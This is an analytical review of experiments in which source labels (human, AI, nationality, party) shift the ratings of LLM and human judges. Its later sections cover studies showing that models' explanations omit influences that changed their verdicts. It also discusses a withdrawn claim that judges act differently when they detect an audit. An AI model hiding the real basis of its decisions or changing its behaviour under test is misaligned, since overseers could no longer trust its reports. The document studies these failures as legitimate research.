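In January 2026, 505 adults in the United States each rated the logic of 32 comments, half of them fallacious, from 1 to 5. Each person saw only one of five conditions, in which the instructions attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or gave no source. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the comments under all five conditions, one comment per prompt, three times each at temperature zero. The table shows the mean ratings for three of the conditions.

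| Judge | Comments | No label | Human label | AI label | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Sound | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 | −0.04 |
| People | Fallacious | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sound | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fallacious | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sound | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fallacious | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 0.12 |
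| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sound | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fallacious | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 0.04 |

People rated sound comments about the same whatever the label, but they rated fallacious comments much more leniently when they believed a human had written them. The human label raised the rating of a fallacious comment by 0.95 points compared with no label, while the AI label made little difference.

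When a label named both a human and AI, ratings resembled those for whichever was named first. Fallacious comments averaged 3.37 under "human with AI assistance" and 2.59 under "AI with human assistance". Participants tended to describe the first label as meaning a person's ideas that AI had polished, and the second as meaning an AI's ideas that a person had checked.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that people read less critically when they believe a human is the main author. Participants in the two conditions with a human as main author finished about three minutes sooner on average, or around six seconds per comment. This fits the eye-tracking result, in which people looked less at health answers with a human label.

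The group with no label behaved like the group with the AI label, which is odd because one might expect readers to assume that people write news comments. Participants seem to have found an undisclosed source suspicious. Their average trust rating was 2.83 for unlabelled commenters, 2.93 under the AI label and 3.69 under the human label, and 461 of the 505 participants ranked "no disclosure" as their least preferred source.

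The gap of 0.82 points, produced by one sentence about authorship, is six times the label effect in the laboratory health study. Misremembered labels don't explain the gap, since it was slightly larger among the 415 people who later identified their condition correctly. The result still needs repeating with other material before anyone relies on its size.

### What the models' null result can support

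Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference between any two labels for the models, and describe the models' judgements as largely source-agnostic. But the last column of the table is positive in all six model rows, with an average gap of 0.20 points. That is close to the 0.22-point gap among people in the online health survey, which that survey's researchers counted as a clear label effect.

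In the paper's overall test, which pooled the three models and both kinds of comment, the source condition also significantly affected the models' ratings (*p* < 0.001). The tests of individual pairs of labels treated each model and each kind of comment separately, which left 48 comments for each label, and then corrected for the ten possible pairs among five conditions. A real shift of 0.2 or 0.3 points can easily fail to reach significance in such a test.

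The six model rows average 2.94 for the human label, 2.90 for no label, 2.87 for a human with AI assistance, 2.77 for an AI with human assistance and 2.74 for the AI label. The ratings fall as the stated role of AI grows. Compared with no label, the AI label lowers the average rating by 0.16 points and the human label raises it by only 0.04, so the gap between them is mostly a penalty for the AI label, as it was with the placebo in the health experiment.

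Nahar and colleagues repeated the test with two more prompts, one asking for step-by-step analysis and the other casting the model as an expert in logic. Across the three prompts, including the original, the human label has the higher mean in all 18 combinations of model, prompt and kind of comment. These results are not independent, because they use the same models and comments, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be noise.

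Only one comparison in this set reached significance. According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the step-by-step prompt rated sound comments higher with no label (mean 3.21) than with the AI label (2.94). But the paper's table lists those means under the original prompt, and gives 2.92 and 2.35 for the step-by-step prompt. The mean was lower with the AI label under both prompts, so the significant result was a penalty for that label whichever prompt produced it.

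The null result does support the narrower conclusion that a human label did not make these models more forgiving of fallacies in particular. People rated sound comments 1.28 points above fallacious ones under the AI label but only 0.42 points above them under the human label. The gaps under the AI and human labels were 0.65 and 0.67 for GPT-5.2, 1.17 and 1.26 for Gemini, and 0.49 and 0.78 for Claude. If anything, the models distinguished the two kinds of comment slightly better under the human label.

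Researchers would need an equivalence test to show that labels make no practical difference. They would decide in advance on the smallest shift that matters, perhaps 0.1 points, and collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. Nahar and colleagues tested for differences instead, and they warn against treating three models as evidence that models in general are unbiased. Two small open models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, also reacted little to the labels, but they only modestly widen the range of models tested.

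A rater whose scores stay steady across labels can still be worse at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones. Without a label, people rated sound comments 1.47 points above fallacious ones, a wider gap than Gemini's 1.34, GPT-5.2's 0.80 or Claude's 0.74. With the human label, people's gap was smaller than that of all three models. A model's second opinion might therefore help a platform catch bad arguments mainly where readers see a human byline. The model would have its own weaknesses, since all three were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition, whereas hasty generalisations were among the fallacies people treated most leniently.

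### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

The choice of models explains little of the disagreement, because both experiments used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sensitivity of the tests probably explains more, since a shift of the same size would be much easier to detect in the health experiment. In that experiment, Sun and colleagues compared only two labels on 300 answers, each with a score averaged over 13 ratings. Nahar and colleagues compared five conditions, with a single whole-number rating for each comment.

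The judges also answered different questions, one about trust and the other about logic, which they could check in the text. That might explain why the labels affected models less in the news experiment, if they really did. It doesn't explain the human results, where labels affected judgments of logic far more than trust in health answers. Being able to check an argument helps only readers who do so, and fallacies are hard to spot. Nahar and colleagues note that even expert annotators often disagreed about the comments in this collection.

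Nahar and colleagues asked people, but not models, how much they trusted the commenter, and found a gap of 0.76 points between the human and AI labels. Sun and colleagues asked models about trust but not about logic. Asking the same models about both trust and logic, using the same texts, would show whether the label's effect depends on the task.

Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that models may inherit their bias from people, because both trusted the human label more. In the news experiment, people and models also favoured the human label over the AI label, but in different ways. People favoured comments labelled human only when the comments were fallacious, while the models penalised comments labelled AI, especially sound ones. Models that had simply copied people should have been more lenient towards fallacious comments labelled human, but none of the three did this much.

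## Political and social statements attributed to people of different nationalities

When a language model judges a political statement, it may associate the stated author's background with particular beliefs. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with short statements on 24 contested topics, changing only the stated author. All four gave lower agreement ratings when the author was "a person from China". *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, looked for similar effects with political parties and campaign groups, and asked when a model is justified in considering the source.

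### Ten versions of the author line

The judges were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek Reasoner from China, in versions dating from November 2024 to January 2025. They also wrote the statements, each producing 50 paragraphs per topic in reply to a request for "the right position to hold", for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated every statement once under each of ten conditions, which makes 192,000 ratings. The prompt for the blind condition gave only the topic and the text. The other nine prompts added that the text was "written by" a person, a person from the US, France or China, an LLM, or one of the four models, identified by name and country.

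The prompt was to rate agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 (given here as percentages), not to judge the quality of the argument. This matters when applying the results to grading, because a fair examiner can give a high mark to an essay while disagreeing with all of it.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer, and mostly around 95%. This is not enough to support Spitale's conclusion, in the University of Zurich's news item about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, that "There is no LLM war of ideologies". The ratings measure how strongly a judge endorses a statement, and the statements were mild enough for models with different views to endorse them all. On healthcare, for example, all four models wrote in favour of universal access, but o3-mini preferred a public-private hybrid, DeepSeek a regulated system with several insurers,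 and Grok 2 and Mistral a single public payer. Average agreement on the structure of healthcare was still above 85% for every pairing.

Taiwan's sovereignty was the clearest exception. Without any label, DeepSeek agreed 91.7% with its own statements on Taiwan but only 56.3% with Grok 2's.

### The fall under Chinese attribution

The Chinese label had its largest effect on the three topics that Germani and Spitale grouped as politics and international relations: Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. The table gives the average change from the blind rating on these topics.

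| Judge | Change under "a person from China", in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | Yes |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 | No |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | Yes |

The preprint says DeepSeek's agreement "dropped to almost 25%", but 24.4 is the amount by which it fell. Mistral's fall is larger than o3-mini's but, unlike o3-mini's, is not significant. This may be because a few very large falls pulled down Mistral's average. The test compares the ranks of the ratings instead of their means, so such falls can lower the average without producing a significant result.

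Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points. The three political topics make up an eighth of the statements but account for about 3.1 of those points, or half. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza, which implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan. The University of Zurich reports a reduction of "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan, presumably for the most affected statements.

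Individual cases were more extreme. DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty when the author was "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained the zero by saying the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China. Its rating of a statement it had written itself condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine fell from 95% to 15%, and its rating of one defending press freedom fell from 95% to 20%. Germani and Spitale chose these cases as illustrations, so they show how far a rating can move but not the usual size of the change.

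The "anti-Chinese bias" described in the paper varied by topic and seems narrower than a general hostility to Chinese authors. The Chinese label had no visible effect on scores for statements about the environment. DeepSeek marked down Chinese authors on media freedom but not on health misinformation or social media regulation. On healthcare, American authors did worse. Grok 2 gave 95% to a call for universal public healthcare from "a person" and 0% to the same words from "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system.

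Germani and Spitale suggest that the models attribute a government's position to people from that country, and then evaluate the statement from that position. Consistent with this, DeepSeek gave two of Grok 2's statements in favour of Taiwanese independence 50% each when no author was named, and 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author. The same attribution seems to apply to Chinese programs as well as Chinese people.

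This account explains why the author line would be unexpected to a judge, but not why that should lower the judge's agreement. A judge's score of zero could reflect its answer to any of three questions: whether the statement is right, whether a Chinese person would have written it, or whether a Chinese person would agree with it. In their prompt, Germani and Spitale asked only about the judge's own agreement. They could have separated these possibilities by also asking how likely it was that the stated author had written the text.

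Whichever question the judge's ratings reflect, a platform that ranked posts by them would push down posts by Chinese authors who disagree with their government on Taiwan or press freedom, but not posts by those who repeat its position.

### Attribution to a model

Labelling the author an LLM changed agreement far less than labelling the author Chinese. Compared with the blind rating, the LLM label lowered agreement across all topics by 0.85 points out of 100 for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. The label "a person" lowered agreement by less for the first three models and raised it by 0.67 points for o3-mini, 0.07 more than the LLM label did.

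Spitale describes this as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". With 4,800 statements, a difference of half a point can be statistically significant without mattering in practice. By comparison, the human label in Sun and colleagues' health experiment raised people's trust by the equivalent of about three points out of 100. The effect may be smaller here partly because the models had so little to disagree with. The experiment also included only text written by LLMs, so the label "a person" was always false.

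When the prompt named the judge itself as the author, average agreement fell for every model except o3-mini. Again, most averages stayed above 85%.

### Party politics and the stated source

Loi had two models rate the strength of policy arguments, which is closer to grading. In this exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 ran conversations with either another copy of itself or GPT-4o. It prompted the other model to rate an argument from 0 to 1, first without a source and then with the argument attributed to each of six sources from across the political spectrum. Of the 26 conversations, 21 used German sources and five used Swiss ones. The ratings differed most for an argument that hostile uses of AI and national security are the main AI risks for government to address.

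| Stated source | Sonnet 4, German sources | Sonnet 4, Swiss sources | GPT-4o, German sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| "Policy researchers" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Politician responsible for or expert in defence | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Security research institute | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Left-wing politician | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Digital-rights group | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
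| Government cybersecurity agency | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Sonnet 4 rated the argument much lower when it was attributed to sources that usually worry more about surveillance than about foreign attackers. GPT-4o also rated it lower, but by much less.

Attributing an argument to an unexpected source did not always lower its score. Germany's debt brake is a constitutional limit on government borrowing, which the pro-market Free Democrats generally defend and many Social Democrats want to loosen. Sonnet 4 gave an argument for keeping it 0.65 with no source and 0.60 when it was attributed to the Social Democrats' co-chair. Its stated reason was that the position seemed inconsistent with the party's usual stance. But it gave an argument for reform 0.65 with no source and 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former Free Democrat finance minister, and took his support as a sign that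 the economic pressure must be severe.

These numbers can't be used to estimate the source's effect. In 24 of the 26 conversations, the model could see its earlier ratings of the same argument when it gave the next one. In all three conversations in the table, the left-wing politician and the digital-rights group came fifth and sixth in the sequence. Loi originally reported that the model's memory was reset between requests. In October 2026, Loi corrected this and withdrew the effect sizes, along with an estimate that the penalty was three times as large for one political side.

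One conversation suggests that ratings could vary much less between sources when the model can't see its earlier answers. Sonnet 4 rated an argument that AI regulation mainly benefits large technology companies in three conversations with a full set of sources. In two of them, the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated sources was 0.25 and 0.30. In the third, the auditor deleted the earlier answers before each new request, and the gap was 0.03. Unlike in the other two, each request in that conversation also contained the argument both with and without its source, so the deletion may not be the reason for the smaller gap.

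*The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), Loi's follow-up study, is better evidence. Loi registered the design in advance and collected 2,976 usable ratings, mostly from five chat systems. The effect of a source depended on the argument it accompanied. OpenAI's Sol rated the national-security argument lower from an anti-war organisation than from a Republican student group, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the case for the debt brake lower from the Greens' youth wing than from the young liberals. The written evaluations that Loi examined included doubts about whether the source would hold such a view. But results for the far-right AfD did not fit a simple rule that ratings fall by the same amount whenever an argument departs from its source's political side. The study has no blind condition, so Loi can't separate penalties for surprising sources from rewards for expected ones.

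### Judges that may recognise the test

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Loi claimed that source effects collapse when a model detects systematic testing, but the claim was withdrawn in the October revision. It rested on eight conversations in which the model gave the same rating seven times in a row. In all eight, the auditor had presented its requests as part of a series, for instance by mentioning "my comparative analysis". However, it had also done this in ten of the 17 conversations in which ratings varied. Loi did not vary this wording while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed, and the conversations often differed in model and argument too.

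There is also a simpler explanation for a run of identical ratings. A model that has just rated an argument 0.75 may repeat that rating when the same text appears under a new name, whether or not it has recognized a test. Two of the eight conversations end with the model stating that sources should not matter, but that statement came after all the ratings and may only describe them.

The withdrawn claim still identifies a real threat to label-swap experiments. They will underestimate the label effect in ordinary use if the judge is more careful when a prompt looks like an audit, and overestimate it if the judge treats a conspicuous author line as a cue that the source should count. Loi's conversations don't show whether either happens.

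This uncertainty matters most for null results, because a judge that gives the same score under every label may be unbiased or may have recognised the experiment. A large effect is harder to dismiss, since it appeared despite any suspicion the judge had. DeepSeek's 24-point drop is therefore more informative than Sonnet 4's seven identical ratings.

The most basic precaution is to put each label in a separate call, as Germani and Spitale did, so that no call contains the comparison. An experimenter can also measure the effect of test detection by running every label under two versions of the instructions, one that reads like ordinary grading and one that announces a bias audit. If a label lowers scores by 8 points under the first version and 2 points under the second, the announcement has removed 6 points of the effect. The judge may detect the test under the ordinary prompt too, so this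 method doesn't show how it would behave in real use. However, similar results under both versions would make test detection a less likely explanation for a null result.

### When a source is evidence

In a press release on the German science news service idw, Germani and Spitale advise users to run a question with and without a source and to suspect bias if the result changes. But even a change too large to be chance proves only that the model used the source. Calling that an error requires knowing how much the source should have counted.

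Bayes' rule gives an answer for a factual claim. Write the judge's initial confidence as odds, so that 60% becomes 60 to 40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio of a label is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose the label "written by a pharmacist" doubles the odds that a claim about a drug is true (a likelihood ratio of 2). A judge that starts at 60% moves from odds of 1.5 to 3, which is 75%, a gain of 15 points. A judge that starts at 99% moves from odds of 99 to 198, which is about 99.5%, a gain of only half a point. Large label effects on close calls, such as those on the evenly matched Queneau passages, therefore don't by themselves show that a judge is irrational.

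The calculation assumes that the label and the text are independent given whether the claim is true. After reading the text, the judge should still find the label twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This assumption often fails because the text can also show the author's expertise. If the text cites the right drug interactions and doses, for example, the judge has already counted much of a pharmacist's knowledge before reading the author line. If the text makes the author's profession obvious, the label adds nothing and the judge should stay at 60%.

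The label must also be reliable. If there is a 50% chance that it was assigned at random, the judge should raise its estimate only half as much, from 60% to 67.5%. In a label swap, all labels are assigned at random, so a judge with this information should not change its estimate at all.

Some effects in these experiments are too large, or have the wrong pattern, to be sensible uses of evidence. Treating agreement ratings as probabilities gives a sense of scale, though they aren't strictly probabilities. DeepSeek's fall from 95% to 15% on Ukraine would require a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 108, meaning that a Chinese author would be about 108 times more likely to write such a statement if it were wrong than if it were right. No likelihood ratio above zero can produce the fall from 85% to 0% on Taiwan. Sonnet 4's drop from 0.65 to 0.35 for the digital-rights group corresponds to a ratio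 of about 1 to 3.4. That is less extreme, but the model was rating the strength of an argument it could read for itself.

The small effects of the labels "a person" and "an LLM" can't all come from judges using authorship as evidence. If they did, a judge's rating without a label should fall between its ratings under the two labels, since a text comes from either a person or a machine, leaving joint authorship aside. But three of Germani and Spitale's judges gave lower ratings under both labels than with no label, and o3-mini gave higher ratings under both. The presence of an author line, whoever it names, probably explains part of these changes.

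A grader therefore has good reason to consider a text's source only when the label is reliable and the task either involves judging credibility or depends on facts the grader can't check, such as conditions on a hospital ward. Expert labels are the most likely to meet these conditions. The source should not change the score for anything the grader can check directly, such as whether a proof is valid. If the rules promise anonymous marking, the grader should ignore the source even when it is informative.

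Many texts contain both kinds of material. A policy essay may include a calculation and a report of a private meeting that readers can't check. Loi recommends ignoring the source when assessing the calculation and explicitly considering it when assessing the report. Nationality is poor evidence for either. It might indicate first-hand experience, but a Chinese author's experience of state-controlled media would, if anything, lend weight to a defence of press freedom, and DeepSeek's agreement with one fell by 75 points when it was attributed to a Chinese author.

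### Written rules for using sources

Loi argues that models already follow a policy about sources, but that it is inconsistent and unwritten. Sonnet 4 treated one politician's unexpected position as a reason for doubt and another's as a reason for belief. In some conversations, its answers to the auditor stated that sources should not count, while in others they justified using sources, without giving a rule for when to do so. Loi therefore proposes an "epistemic constitution", a public set of norms for how AI systems weigh evidence and testimony. The proposal is based on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a system on written principles of conduct.

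Loi calls ignoring sources altogether "Platonic", because it assumes a single correct standard, and accepts this approach for proofs and other material that can be inspected directly. But Loi argues that most claims a model evaluates are testimony, and that ignoring the speaker then discards relevant information. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is dangerous has more to lose than a health campaigner who says the same, so the admission may deserve extra credit. The Social Democrats' co-chair and the Chinese supporters of Taiwan received less credit instead.

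Such credit is due only if the attribution is genuine, the statement puts the speaker at a real disadvantage, and the judge knows enough about the context to assess that disadvantage. Loi also wants judges to base their expectations on a source's documented commitments instead of stereotypes, which would rule out inferring a view of Taiwan from the words "a person from China". A judge should also assess separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and how likely it is that the source made the argument. The explanations in the audit tended to mix these assessments, so that doubt about the attribution lowered the rating of the argument.

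Fixed rules could cover some of this, for example by giving the same extra weight to every admission against interest. But Loi argues that no list of rules could anticipate how much people risk by disagreeing with their own side, because this varies between parties, institutions and countries. Loi's "Liberal" alternative guides reasoning about sources without prescribing conclusions. It accepts a norm if people who share the goal of sound collective inquiry could not reasonably reject it, a test adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

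A defender of source-blind grading can reasonably reply that anyone can detect a violation of that rule by swapping the label. Under Loi's norms, almost any difference in scores between labels could have a legitimate explanation, and two systems could score the same text differently while both complied. An author with a low mark would have to dispute the judge's estimate of political or social harm, relying on a written explanation that may not reflect how the judge reached the score. If surprising sources earn credit, a dishonest author could also gain by inventing one, and a judge that sees only a line of text usually can't tell.

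Loi proposes that the judge state its uncertainty in such cases, and concedes that the norms have yet to be turned into auditable standards. That concession matters more for grading than for other uses. An assistant that helps someone decide what to believe about a medicine would be worse if it ignored whether a claim came from a pharmacist or an anonymous post. An examiner can usually grade without the author's name, and a school or journal that needs to assess credibility can ask for a separate score. This would keep two of Loi's three assessments apart without relying on the judge to separate them. It is unknown whether current models could follow the rest of the norms, because neither of Loi's studies gave a model the norms and measured what changed.

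## Answers labelled expert, human, AI or unknown, and what judges say about the label

Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels on two answers and counted how many of the judge's explanations mentioned the labels. Source labels changed some of the judge's choices, but almost none of its explanations mentioned them. The evidence that explanations omit the labels is stronger than the evidence that source labels change choices, since several of the measured changes are small enough to be due to chance.

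### Four source labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran the first version of the experiment on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations posted on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The larger 2026 study drew on the same two collections. Its six judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B.

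Each prompt ended with a sentence about each answer, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first answer when it had the first-named label than when the labels were swapped. The Gemini 2.5 Flash rows come from the 2025 paper and the others from the 2026 paper.

| Judge | Texts | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
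|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ELI5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ELI5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | LitBench | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | LitBench | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench | 6 | 22 | 5 |

Qwen3 and Llama 3 also favoured the human label over the LLM label on ELI5, by 7 and 6 points respectively. GPT-4o's 6-point shift on ELI5 is reported as 4 points in the 2025 paper, so such figures can easily change by a couple of points between versions of the same experiment.

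The 2025 study also tried an expert label, "written by a human expert in the field". GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when it had the expert label and the other answer had the unknown label, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. This 18-point shift is larger than the 7-point shift for an ordinary human author. Both papers therefore rank the labels as expert, human, LLM, unknown. But the expert label's top rank is based on only one judge and one set of answers. It also relies on comparing two separate shifts, because the expert and human labels were never paired. A judge also has better reason to consider the expert label than any of the others.

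The unknown label can't serve as a blind condition because its wording, "generated by an unknown source", may have influenced the judges. The LLM label also said "generated", while the human label said "written", so a judge might have taken the unknown source to be a machine. It might also have treated the secrecy as suspicious, as readers of news comments did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. The 2025 paper describes a prompt with no labels but gives no results from it, so it is unclear whether the shifts came from judges rewarding human authors or penalising the alternatives.

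The effect of a label also depends on which label it is compared with. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on LitBench, the human label had a 6-point advantage over unknown, and the LLM label had a 5-point advantage over unknown. If each label had a fixed value, human would therefore have a 1-point advantage over LLM, but the measured advantage was 22 points.

Position bias makes the three shifts harder to compare, because each starts from a different baseline. Averaged over both label assignments, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story 82% of the time when the labels were human and unknown, 72% when they were human and LLM, and about 56% when they were LLM and unknown. The stories stayed in the same order, so the choice of labels apparently changed how strongly the judge preferred the first position.

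### Flips and net shifts

Both papers define their main measure, the verdict shift rate, as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but the numbers they report are differences in how often the judge chose the first answer. Some of the shifts for gender labels are negative, which a share of verdicts can't be.

The two measures can differ considerably. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled human and the other LLM, and then sees them again with the labels exchanged. In 90 pairs it chooses the same answer both times, the first answer in 45 and the second in 45. In 8 pairs it chooses whichever answer is labelled human, and in 2 pairs whichever is labelled LLM. The judge therefore chooses the first answer 45 + 8 = 53 times when that answer is labelled human, and 45 + 2 = 47 times when it is labelled LLM. The difference is 6 percentage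 points, but 10% of the verdicts flipped.

Many other combinations of flips would produce the same difference:

| Flips towards the human label | Flips towards the LLM label | Share of verdicts that flip | Net shift | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6% | 6 points | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 10% | 6 points | 0.11 |
| 23 | 17 | 40% | 6 points | 0.43 |

The judge in the last row is far less stable than the judge in the first, but both would have the same published figure. An unstable judge is a problem for the person whose essay it grades, even if its errors cancel out on average.

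The last column comes from treating each flip as a coin toss, since a flip is as likely to go one way as the other if the labels have no consistent effect. Small changes to a prompt can tip close calls in both directions, even at temperature zero. The probability of 8 or more heads in 10 tosses is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 5.5%. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 6 points is significant only if every flip goes the same way, since even 7 flips against 1 give a *p* of 0.07.

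Most of the source effects on ELI5 are therefore too small to establish individually without knowing how many judgements flipped in each direction. GPT-4o's net shift of 16 points on LitBench is more convincing, because it would be significant even if half of all pairs had flipped (33 flips against 17 gives p = 0.03). All 18 shifts in the table of source labels also favour the label that the papers rank higher. These results aren't independent, but they would be unlikely to all point the same way if the labels had no effect. There is good evidence that these judges preferred human to LLM labels, but the ELI5 figures are too imprecise to rank the judges by bias.

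### Mentions of the label

Explanations from four of the six judges never mentioned the source label. Gemma 3's explanations mentioned it 0.5% of the time on ELI5 and 1.5% on LitBench, and Qwen3's did so 2% of the time on ELI5 and never on LitBench. Each rate is an average over both label assignments, so Qwen3's 2% means about four explanations in 200.

The judges did not ignore every kind of label in their explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues also labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. Here are the results for five of the judges:

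| Judge | ELI5: shift towards 2025 | ELI5: explanations mentioning the date | LitBench: shift towards 2025 | LitBench: explanations mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the date on either set of texts, and its choices on LitBench shifted by 71 points.

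Gemma 3 and Qwen3 often mentioned the date of ELI5 answers, but it affected them about as much as it affected GPT-4o and Llama 3, which never mentioned it. On LitBench, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 almost never mentioned the date, although its effect on their judgments fell by only a few points. This may be because recency seems like a good reason to prefer a factual answer, which might contain newer information, but a poor reason to prefer a story. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o didn't mention the date even when judging factual answers.

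The 2026 paper concludes that labels, including date labels, generally have more effect on creative writing than on factual answers. The table contradicts this for dates, since all five judges shifted more on ELI5. Labels that described the author as educated or uneducated fit the pattern better, with an average shift towards the educated author of about 31 points on ELI5 and 41 on LitBench. Qwen3's shift was 51 points on ELI5 and 74 on LitBench, yet it mentioned education in 76% of its ELI5 explanations and only 13% of its LitBench ones.

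Judges can also mention a label that has no clear effect on their choices. When the labels described the authors as Black and white, Qwen3 referred to ethnicity in 92 of its 200 ELI5 explanations (46%) and Gemma 3 in 25%, but the net shift in choices was only 3 points for Qwen3 and zero for Gemma 3. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the date, although it moved 30 in every 100 of its choices. Someone auditing these judges by reading their explanations would therefore worry more about ethnicity than about the date, which had the larger effect.

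Part of this mismatch may come from different counting rules. The 2025 paper counts an explanation only if it gives the label as a reason for the verdict, while the 2026 paper counts any explicit reference to the label. Under the 2026 rule, an explanation that dismissed the author's ethnicity as irrelevant would count as acknowledging it.

The acknowledgement rate also covers explanations for pairs where the label made no difference. In the invented set of 100 pairs, exchanging the labels changed the verdict in only 10. If the judge mentioned the label only when it changed a verdict, and always did so then, its acknowledgement rate would be between 5% and 10%, depending on whether the label changed one or both verdicts in each of those pairs. A rate of zero is still too low, but a judge that is rarely swayed by a label should not be expected to have a rate near 100%. Claude 3 Haiku's date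 results avoid this problem because a net shift of 71 points means that at least 71 of the 100 pairs flipped, yet none of the explanations mentioned the date.

The 2026 paper also suggests that open models mention the labels in their explanations more often than closed ones do. That difference comes mainly from Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Llama 3 is open too, but it never mentioned the date and mentioned education in only 7% of its ELI5 explanations.

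### Why explanations omit the label

Language models doing other tasks also leave out of their explanations what influenced their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) steered models towards wrong answers, for example by giving them worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then wrote step-by-step reasoning that supported the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) found that newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, also followed hints that they rarely acknowledged.

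Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) improved the measurement in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one attribute and tested whether decisions flipped more often in one direction than the other. They checked whether responses mentioned the attribute only in pairs where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion, but only 12.4% of its responses in flipped cases cited religion as a factor. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other. The 3.7-point shift came from 2,500 applications and had a *p*-value below one in a million, whereas a shift of that size in 100 pairs would be impossible to distinguish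 from chance.

Responses from different models also vary a great deal in what they mention. One attribute related to race came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. Some of Grok's responses mentioned it only to call it irrelevant. Even people find such cases hard to code. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 responses, and their agreement was substantial but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect).

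Researchers disagree about what it implies when a judge's explanation doesn't mention the label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, but that nobody should treat it as a sufficient account of the model's decision without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that an explanation compresses a very large calculation into a few sentences, so it can leave out a real influence and still be accurate about the influences it includes.

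Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open models with hints like "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention it. They then sampled many explanations per question. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. For the other two models, it stayed below 0.5. For hints in the form of hidden metadata or black squares beside the suggested answer, extra samples made almost no difference.

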